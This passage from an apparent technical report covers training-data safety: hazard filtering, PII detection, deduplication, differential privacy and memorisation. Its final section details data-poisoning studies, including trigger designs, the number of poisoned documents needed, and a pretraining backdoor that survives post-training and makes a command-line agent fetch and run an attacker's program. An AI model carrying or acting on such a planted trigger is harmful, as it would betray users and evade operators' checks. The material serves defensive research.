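The 10,000-step attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make, but they did not test how hard it would be to assemble truly dangerous data.

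Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. A filtered model with a web search tool may therefore be able to look up much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking did stop models from answering well with the summaries, and a model with both defences did best overall, but none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied summaries.

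The models were small, and the researchers stopped training them while their abilities were still modest. The tests also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon.

### Anthropic's results and the tests of 2026

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. At the chosen threshold, it reduced accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in general knowledge, science, code or prose. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. By the same calculation, the weak filter in Deep Ignorance removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing when the model could see the answer options. Anthropic's test covered more kinds of weapon, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Chen and colleagues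 did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against relying on this method for chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only very specific information had little effect, and that removing enough to matter would probably make models much less useful for science. He also expected models to find more information themselves using tools, which agrees with the results for supplied summaries in Deep Ignorance. He gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how good the filters were.

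Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied whether a more precise filter would lose less useful text. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to knowledge of biology.

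The effect also grew with model size. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, they estimated that an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation to match a document-filtered model at predicting medical text, and over 7,000 times less to match a model trained with hidden tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and that this effect was also greater in larger models.

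Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results are less encouraging for filters that delete whole documents, like the one in Deep Ignorance. They compared filtering with RMU, which makes a trained model unlearn a subject. At the largest model size, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the subjects, models and rival methods differed from those in Deep Ignorance, but it suggests that document filtering doesn't generally give a tenfold advantage.

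They also found that adding even a few random errors to the labels made the filter much less effective. Their best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. A stricter threshold could compensate for label errors, but the model then needed more training to recover its other abilities.

*DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main baseline for a different approach, which keeps the hazardous text and uses it during pretraining to make the subject harder for the model to learn later.

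### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Some content is illegal to possess, so a developer cannot simply collect a sample and label it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of image links and captions, included links to child sexual abuse material. To search without viewing the material, he used LAION's own safety scores to select suspicious links, and specialist services compared the images with hashes of known abuse images. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. O'Brien and colleagues cite his report as evidence that modern training datasets contain abusive content.

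LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after matching its links and image hashes against lists from Stanford, the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links and kept about 5.5 billion.

That is about one link in 2.5 million, which shows why matching against lists was more practical than using a classifier. A classifier with a false positive rate of only 0.01% would have flagged about 550,000 harmless images. But matching against a list of known images cannot detect new ones, so the reissued dataset excludes only material that the partner organisations had already recorded. The reissue also did not affect the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained. Anyone who still holds the original has to remove the same links and delete the images.

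### What filters remove by mistake

Filtering pages with a word list can remove harmless text, because the list can't distinguish an insult from a health leaflet or from somebody describing their own life. C4, a web dataset that developers have used to train many language models, excludes any page containing a word from a list of "bad words". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this list removed about 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in White-aligned English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mention gay or lesbian people, many of which were not offensive or sexual.

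Learned classifiers can have a similar effect without a list. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted tweets in African American English less well than models trained on FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier also reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel. A developer can look for such losses before training by comparing removal rates across dialects, groups and topics. This requires only the filter's decisions and a labelled sample.

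Deleting whole documents increases these losses. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) notes that document-level rules can discard a lot of high-quality text, and that filtering by line is more precise but takes more computation. In the internet provider's data, a profanity filter would remove many of the angriest complaints, including the parts where staff calmed the customer down. Blanking out the swear words instead would keep those parts, which are among the most useful examples for a support assistant.

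Removing toxic text can also make a model harder to correct later. Rathi and Radford report that Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) found models pretrained on less undesirable content harder to train to refuse requests properly. O'Brien and colleagues describe similar results from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), where some filtered models, even after safety training, were more vulnerable to certain attacks than unfiltered ones.

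O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees them lacks the facts. A model needs no special facts to be rude or willing to help with a harmful request, and it can pick up these behaviours from ordinary text. Seeing toxic language may help the model recognise what it should avoid. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

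Rathi and Radford's refusal tests partly support it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. They think telling an unfamiliar subject from a familiar one is easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. However, the model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers who filter whole documents should therefore test for unnecessary refusals as well as for the knowledge they meant to remove.

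Maini and colleagues address toxic text by combining a safety classifier with other measures, such as rewriting unsafe passages and adding examples of refusals. The model can still learn what harmful requests look like and how to respond to them.

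## Removing personal data and repeated text

After filtering out unsuitable documents, developers look for personal details in the rest and replace only those details. They also remove repeated text, which a model is more likely to memorise.

### Finding personal data and secrets

The internet provider needs to find personal data, such as names, addresses and account numbers, and secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Customers sometimes type both into a chat while asking for help with a router.

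Pattern matching searches for text of a certain form and takes less computation than the other methods. A pattern for payment cards might look for 16 digits and then apply the Luhn check, an arithmetic test that every valid card number passes and nine out of ten random numbers fail. Patterns work well for email addresses but not for names, which have no fixed form. Penedo and colleagues relied on patterns to replace email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) in FineWeb, but they did not replace names.

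A named-entity model uses the surrounding words to classify each word as part of a name, an address or something else. The most expensive method is a language-model reviewer, a general model instructed to list every identifier in a text. If the reviewer runs on another company's servers, the provider has to send the data it is trying to protect to that company.

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on the same 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. The most sensitive details in the records included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

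| Detector | Method | F1, all details | Recall, most sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, originally from Microsoft | Patterns and a named-entity model | 0.20 | 7% |
| GLiNER | Named-entity model that accepts a list of things to find | 0.32 | 42% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Small model that labels every token | 0.51 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | Language-model reviewer | 0.60 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language-model reviewer | 0.64 | 77% |

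Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Even the best detector missed almost a quarter of the most sensitive details. These scores would probably differ for a company that works only in English, because many of the 25 languages tested have few resources for training detectors.

Privacy Filter can run on a laptop, so the internet provider could use it without sending its conversations anywhere. In the tool's model card, OpenAI (2026) reports 98% recall on a large artificial dataset. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured 84% on artificial customer-support text in English and 49% on financial text. The gap is partly due to scoring, because Uppala counted an identifier as found only if the tool marked exactly where it began and ended, whereas OpenAI counted individual tokens.

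On the support text, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but only 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. It still did better overall than Presidio, GLiNER and GPT-4o. Newer tools also have trouble with specialist text. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that its detector had a recall of 72% on legal text and 68% on medical text.

In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home number is", but only 32% of those that appeared alone. Customers often answer a question with just a number, so the provider should run the detector on whole conversations instead of single messages.

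The provider would probably benefit more from labelling a few hundred of its own conversations than from switching tools. Uppala fine-tuned an older model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 100 labelled support texts in each of French, German and Spanish, and it outperformed Privacy Filter in all three languages. On a set of artificial English texts, XLM-RoBERTa needed about 500 examples to do so. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's own F1 from 0.55 to 0.96 by fine-tuning it on a tenth of a legal and medical dataset. Some of that gain came from learning the dataset's labelling rules, which count only details about the person who wrote the text.

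OpenAI reports 96.5% recall and 75% precision in detecting credentials in program code. The provider should also cancel any working password or key it finds, because other people may already have seen it.

Measured recall also depends on what the labels count as an identifier. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two public test sets and scored four detectors against both the old and the new labels. For each kind of identifier, they set each detector to raise a false alarm in at most one in a thousand real chatbot conversations. Their own detector's output was the same in both comparisons, but it found 91% of driving licence numbers according to the new labels and 31% according to the old ones.

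The old labels counted many codes as personal data even though nothing in the text explained them. One was a supposed passport number in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" The new labels require supporting context. Hsu and Berlin trained their detector on labels of this kind, so the comparison favours it. The old labels may be better for cleaning training data, because a model can memorise a passport number even when the text doesn't identify it as one.

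### What 95% recall leaves behind

Suppose the 200,000 conversations contain 60,000 identifiers. A detector with 95% recall finds 57,000 of them and leaves 3,000. With the 84% that Uppala measured on support text, it would leave 9,600. Precision on that text was only 46%, so the detector would also wrongly mark about 59,000 other pieces of text. (Some of these would be real identifiers with slightly misplaced boundaries.)

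Repeated details are especially hard to remove completely. Suppose a customer gives her address in thirty messages. If the detector has a 95% chance of catching each mention, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all thirty is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent. For example, if she writes her address in an unusual way, the detector might miss every mention.

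The provider can only estimate the detector's recall. If people read 1,000 conversations and find 300 identifiers, of which the detector caught 285, the measured recall is 95%. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 97%, so between about 1,900 and 4,900 identifiers remain. The range should be wider, because identifiers tend to cluster in the same conversations.

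A second detector of a different type will usually find some of what the first one missed. But both may miss the same rare surnames and misspelled streets, so multiplying their separate miss rates would overstate their combined recall. The provider should measure combined recall directly on the labelled sample.

### Choosing a replacement

The method of replacement cannot make up for a weak detector. As *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) points out, every method has the same recall ceiling as the detector it relies on. The choice does affect what the model learns from the identifiers that the detector found. Take the message "Hi Maria, the engineer will visit 14 Mill Lane on Tuesday":

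| Replacement | Result | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Hi, the engineer will visit on Tuesday. | To leave out details, or to write broken sentences |
| Type label | Hi NAME, the engineer will visit ADDRESS on Tuesday. | Which kind of detail belongs there, and to write the label itself |
| Consistent invented value | Hi Anna, the engineer will visit 9 Orchard Road on Tuesday. | To write natural sentences, but also to state invented details as facts |

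Privacy Filter replaces personal data with type labels by default. These labels suit the provider if its software can fill them in from the customer's account. Otherwise, the assistant may greet people as "NAME".

Replacing personal data with invented values keeps the text natural. The values should be consistent within a conversation so that, for example, an engineer goes to the same address the customer gave earlier. It is safer to change them between conversations. If the provider gave a customer the same invented address everywhere, anybody with the data could link her conversations, and the address would appear many times in the model's training data. Invented phone numbers should come from the ranges that regulators reserve for fiction, because otherwise the assistant may give users a stranger's number.

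Invented values also disguise the identifiers the detector missed. If 57,000 invented details are mixed with 3,000 real ones, someone who extracts an address from the model cannot easily tell whether it is real. If type labels are used instead, any address that remains is obviously real.

Presidio can also replace an identifier with a hash. Hashing phone numbers without a secret key is a poor choice, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match.

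### Identification without names

Even removing every name and number would not make the conversations anonymous. A customer who mentions that she runs the only bakery in her village and moved there in March may be easy to identify. In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. They argue that recall is a poor measure of this risk because it gives every detail equal weight. A tool that removes gender but misses date of birth scores the same as one that does the opposite, yet it leaves people much easier to identify.

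In one study, researchers wrote artificial texts using US census data, ran 12 anonymisation tools on them and had a language model infer personal details from the anonymised texts. They counted a person as identified if the model inferred a direct identifier, such as an address, or a combination of other details that fewer than five people in the country were likely to share. On average, the model identified 44% of people when the texts gave details in a standard form, and 69% when the texts gave them in unusual forms. Most of the tools failed to reduce the risk from details that a text only implied.

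Web search makes identification easier. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people and asked language models to name the person in each. When they masked the named entities in a sample of the interviews whose subjects models had identified, at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but several models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

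The 85.3% figure probably overstates the danger to the provider's customers. The people in the study had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, and most broadband customers have a smaller public record. An outsider would also have to extract a conversation from the model before trying to identify anyone from it. But Krčo and colleagues explain that EU data protection law still applies to data with the names removed, because it classes such data as pseudonymous rather than anonymous.

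Removing identifiers can also leave the sensitive fact in place. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,000 artificial medical records. They added 100 more records, each containing a made-up drug name as its secret and appearing one to 64 times. Privacy Filter replaced the patients' names and addresses with type labels but left the drug names, and the model leaked them about as readily as a model trained on the unedited records. The experiment did not test whether the labels protected the patients' names.

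Asking a language model to rewrite each record worked much better. Its instructions were to keep common medical information but invent a plausible replacement for any rare detail that could help identify the patient. In the provider's data, the village bakery might become a shop in a nearby town. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, leakage stayed low even for secrets with 64 copies, and the fine-tuned model lost little ability.

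Rewriting gives no mathematical guarantee, and the rewriter may change facts that matter, such as a router's model number. Reading the rewritten text is also a poor way to judge its value for training. When Zhao and colleagues had another language model rate the rewritten records, higher quality ratings tended to go with less capable fine-tuned models.

### Finding near-copies with MinHash

Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. The usual method for finding near-copies, such as two versions of a news article with different headlines, is MinHash, which estimates how many word sequences two documents share.

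The program first lists every sequence of, say, five consecutive words in each document. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Calculating this for every pair would take too long, as even 200,000 conversations make about 20 billion pairs. MinHash reduces each document to a short list of numbers. To produce each number, the program applies a different hash function to every word sequence in the document and keeps the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is s, because the smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, and their minimums match only if that sequence appears in both.

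The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b groups of r numbers. It treats two documents as copies if all the numbers in at least one group match. The chance that a given group matches is sʳ, so the chance that at least one of the b groups matches is:

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used five-word sequences and 112 hash functions, split into 14 groups of 8. If two documents have a similarity of 0.75, the chance that all 8 hashes in a given group match is 0.75⁸, or about 10%. The chance that none of the 14 groups matches is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%, so the program detects about 77% of such pairs.

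| Similarity of the pair | Chance that FineWeb's settings catch it |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 99% |

More groups would catch more pairs but also match more documents that are not copies. More numbers per group would have the opposite effect.

These settings suit web pages better than short messages. If two 300-word pages differ by one word in the middle, only five of the sequences in each are different, and their similarity is 0.97. But "your engineer will arrive on Tuesday between nine and noon" and the same sentence with "Friday" share only one of their 11 different sequences, so their similarity is 0.09 and MinHash will almost certainly miss the pair. The provider would need another way to find standard staff replies, such as replacing dates and names with labels and then searching for exact copies. Comparing whole documents also won't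 find an address that recurs in thirty otherwise different conversations.

Removing more copies does not always improve a model. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated all the snapshots together, they removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones, and models trained on the result did hardly better than models trained without this step. In one old snapshot, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed, with more advertising and lists of keywords. They therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that Common Crawl copied in several snapshots can still appear in FineWeb many times.

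### How repetition affects memorisation

Much of the evidence for deduplication comes from two studies from 2022. In one, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found a 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in the web dataset C4. Models they trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Besides using MinHash, they removed any passage of at least 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere, which catches paragraphs copied between otherwise different pages.

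Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that, on average, models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Removing nine of ten copies could therefore cut the risk of reproducing the sequence by far more than 90%.

A later test, in 2026, found no measurable gain from deduplication. Zhao and colleagues cite research by Shilov and colleagues showing that approximate copies can also cause memorisation. A model may therefore memorise a passage even if all its variants are too different for MinHash to match.

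Repetition also seems to explain less in fine-tuning. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that leakage generally rose with the number of copies. They repeated whole records word for word, whereas the names in the hospital data appeared in many different contexts.

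The names in the hospital study appeared only in the model's input, never in the answers it learned to write. The internet provider therefore can't assume that customers' messages are safe just because it trains the assistant to produce only the staff's replies.

Removing one person's data can also expose somebody else's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, studied email addresses and found three effects:

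- Similar-looking addresses later in training can make a model reveal addresses from earlier in training that it had not revealed before. This accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses in their experiments.
- Adding some people's addresses can increase memorisation of other people's, by as much as 7.5 times.
- If a developer removes the addresses that can be extracted and trains again, the new model may reveal addresses that were previously safe.

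If a customer asks for her data to be deleted and the provider retrains the assistant without her conversations, the provider should test the new model for leaks of everybody's data.

### Differential privacy

Finding and replacing identifiers protects only what the detector recognises. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every training item, whatever it contains. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra item. A training method M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

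Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Including the item can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. The formula must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a conversation was in the training data. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, and nothing they learn from the model can raise that estimate above 88% (7.4/8.4), ignoring δ. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly a guarantee, although the actual protection is often much better than this limit implies.

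Training normally calculates how to adjust the weights for a batch of examples, and this adjustment is called a gradient. The private version, DP-SGD, adds two steps. The first is clipping, in which the program calculates a gradient gᵢ for each example separately and shrinks any that is larger than a limit C. The second is to add random noise in proportion to C, so that nobody can tell from the total whether a particular example was present. For a batch of B examples, the result is:

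g = (1/B) × (Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

With C = 1, for instance, a gradient of size 5 shrinks to size 1, while one of size 0.5 is unchanged. Unusual examples tend to have large gradients, so clipping reduces what the model learns from them, including useful rare facts. The noise makes every step less accurate. Larger batches reduce its effect by spreading the same noise over more examples, but they need more computation.

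Google used this method to pretrain VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters, which it released in September 2025. The guarantee has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google detected no memorisation in its own tests. The method greatly reduced the model's ability. VaultGemma answered about 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, VaultGemma scored about 39% and Gemma 3 1B about 62%. Google judged VaultGemma to be about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

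VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of text, not to a person. If the customer's new address had been in thirty sequences, the combined ε would be up to 60, which is far too high to give meaningful protection. Deduplicating the data and replacing identifiers before private training is therefore still worthwhile. A developer can also treat all of one person's data as a single item, but must then know which data belongs to whom and usually add more noise.

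The loss of performance from private fine-tuning varies widely. With ε = 6, Szep and colleagues saw the model's score on the discharge summaries fall only from 0.71 to 0.70. On 2,553 pathology reports, a much smaller dataset, it fell from 0.86 to 0.55. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, private training with ε = 8 kept leakage low even for secrets with 64 copies, for which the formal guarantee would be meaningless, but it reduced the model's ability more than most other methods did.

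Szep and colleagues also measured the benefit of private training on the discharge summaries. When given the text before a name and the name's first letter, models with ordinary fine-tuning completed 46 names correctly on average, and privately trained models completed 27. The original model, which had never seen the summaries, guessed 25 correctly. The researchers say the reduction of about 40% from private training leaves a lot of room for improvement, but that may be too pessimistic, because the privately trained models completed only two more names than the original model.

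### Goldfish loss, masked fine-tuning and preference training

Several methods are less demanding than differential privacy but offer no guarantee. Goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, skips some tokens when scoring the model's predictions during training. With k = 4, it skips about one token in four, so the model is not trained to predict those tokens and has to guess them when it reproduces the passage. The preceding words determine which tokens are skipped, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps and repetition does not reveal the missing tokens.

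In the test by Zhao and colleagues, goldfish loss preserved the model's ability but protected the secret drug names poorly. Short secrets are harder to protect because they may contain no skipped tokens. If the skipped tokens are effectively random, a 50-token passage is almost certain to contain at least one, but a three-token name has a 42% chance (0.75³) of containing none. Goldfish loss is therefore better at preventing a model from reciting long articles than at protecting names and account numbers.

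Masked fine-tuning changes the data instead. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) kept the first copy of each email address in 10,000 messages from the energy company Enron and replaced every later copy with an invented address of similar form. One address had occurred 879 times. They then gave the fine-tuned model 16,000 prompts from ordinary web pages. On average, its output contained about 12 of the 24,480 real addresses (0.05%), compared with about 75 (0.31%) after ordinary fine-tuning.

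Joshi and Smith put the reduction at 81%, although the averages in their results imply 84%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 5.7%. Removing the message headers that contained repeated addresses worked less well, reducing leaked addresses by 69% and raising perplexity by 24%. The paper names two sets of text for measuring perplexity, one from Enron and one from Wikipedia, so it is unclear which kind of text the model became worse at predicting. Someone deliberately trying to extract addresses would probably obtain more than the ordinary web prompts produced.

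Keeping the first copy makes sense only if the model needs the real address for a later task. The internet provider's assistant can look up a customer's details in her account, so the provider has no reason to leave even one copy in the training data.

Preference training can reduce leakage after fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues trained models on pairs of texts to prefer the version with personal details masked over the one that included them. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the number of names completed correctly fell from 48 to 3, while the score for follow-up plans fell from 0.74 to 0.70. In models with one billion parameters, the number of names fell only from 46 to 31 on average. The larger model had guessed 83 names correctly before any fine-tuning, so the fall to 3 suggests that it had learned to avoid writing names, though it may still have memorised some of them.

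## How little poisoned data is enough, and how much ordinary filters let through

A carefully written poisoned page can pass ordinary filters, so some poison will probably reach the training data. How much that matters depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model.

### 250 documents at every model size

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to plant more documents to poison them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of documents matters more than the share.

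The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

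Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and a run of random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. An attack counted as successful if the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

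The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, but the attack worked about equally well on both. If a developer worried only about poison that reached 0.1% of the larger dataset, that threshold would be about 600 times the amount the attack needed.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a disruptive but simple behaviour, because they could measure it during pretraining. More complex behaviours may take more documents. They also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, although they tested this only on fairly small models and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a model straight after pretraining, but the model the internet provider downloaded has also had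 post-training.

### Adding clean data

Five months before that study, the NSA published advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean data so that the model forgets the poison. The extra data could be slightly altered copies of existing examples. The advice applies only if there are few poisoned examples.

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a very small number of poisoned examples was enough for the attack to work, and adding clean data did not prevent it. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Its size might have made up for the poisoned examples being a smaller share of its data, but the attack was also about as effective when the researchers varied the amount of clean text and kept the model size the same.

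The result was similar when the researchers used fine-tuning to plant a more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The internet provider therefore can't rely on its genuine conversations, even 200,000 of them, to cancel out the effect of a planted group.

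Clean data seems to help more when the model trains on it after the poison. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They then trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had distributed the poison, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern.

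This makes the official advice hard to apply. A developer who doesn't know which documents are poisoned cannot arrange for the clean ones to come later. The developer could finish training on a smaller, carefully checked dataset, but this might only weaken the backdoor without removing it.

### A planted command that survived post-training

Poisoning is more dangerous in an agent, a system in which a language model takes actions such as running computer commands. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoning only the pretraining data could make a finished agent run an attacker's command.

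The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The researchers then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. This post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

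The planted command would download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The researchers tried two triggers. One was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally in a request from someone at Anthropic. The other was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads.

They gave each model about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and tried each prompt 32 times. Their main measure, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of the 32 tries. The appendix also gives the share of all single tries in which it appeared. These are the averages of three training runs after all post-training:

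| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Unusual characters, at least once in 32 tries | Unusual characters, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Pass@32 is a reasonable measure of the danger to a company with many users, because an attacker may get many tries and need only one to work. The single-try figure is closer to the risk in one request. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file path, it ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across training runs.

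If every prompt with the unusual characters had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, about 44% of them would produce it at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²). Only 10.5% did, so the backdoor must work fairly often on a small group of prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries. At every size, their average score on general tests was within one percentage point of the clean models', so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

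Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, produced the 92.7%, while those that showed it in sample conversations produced only 3.2% with the same model and trigger. A filter that removed chat transcripts from web data would therefore miss the more effective kind of poisoned document.

These results required far more poison than the gibberish backdoor did. Judging by the amounts Hu and colleagues report, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. They also tried smaller amounts, but only with the unusual characters and with one training run for each amount. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in a similar run with the full amount. They did not test whether the file-path backdoor would survive with so few documents. The two studies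 together therefore do not show that 250 web pages can take over an agent.

### Does a larger model make poisoning easier?

The attack success rate rose steeply with model size in this experiment, whereas the gibberish backdoor worked about equally well at every size. Differences in the amount of clean data may partly explain this. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so the larger models had no extra clean text to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text. If larger models learn more from each poisoned document but extra clean text slightly weakens the poison, the two effects could roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar, citing earlier work in which larger models were easier to poison.

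The two teams also measured success at different points. Hu and colleagues think larger models retain a rare association better through post-training. Before post-training, Pass@32 for the file path did not rise steadily with model size (8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% from the smallest model to the largest), which fits this idea. But the models had not yet learned the test's conversation format, so those early figures may be a poor measure of what they had absorbed.

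Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted short questions and answers that favoured one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.

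With 0.1% poisoned data, the largest model favoured the planted brand in 71.5% of tests after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The largest model kept less than 15% of the original effect, while the smallest kept about 40%.

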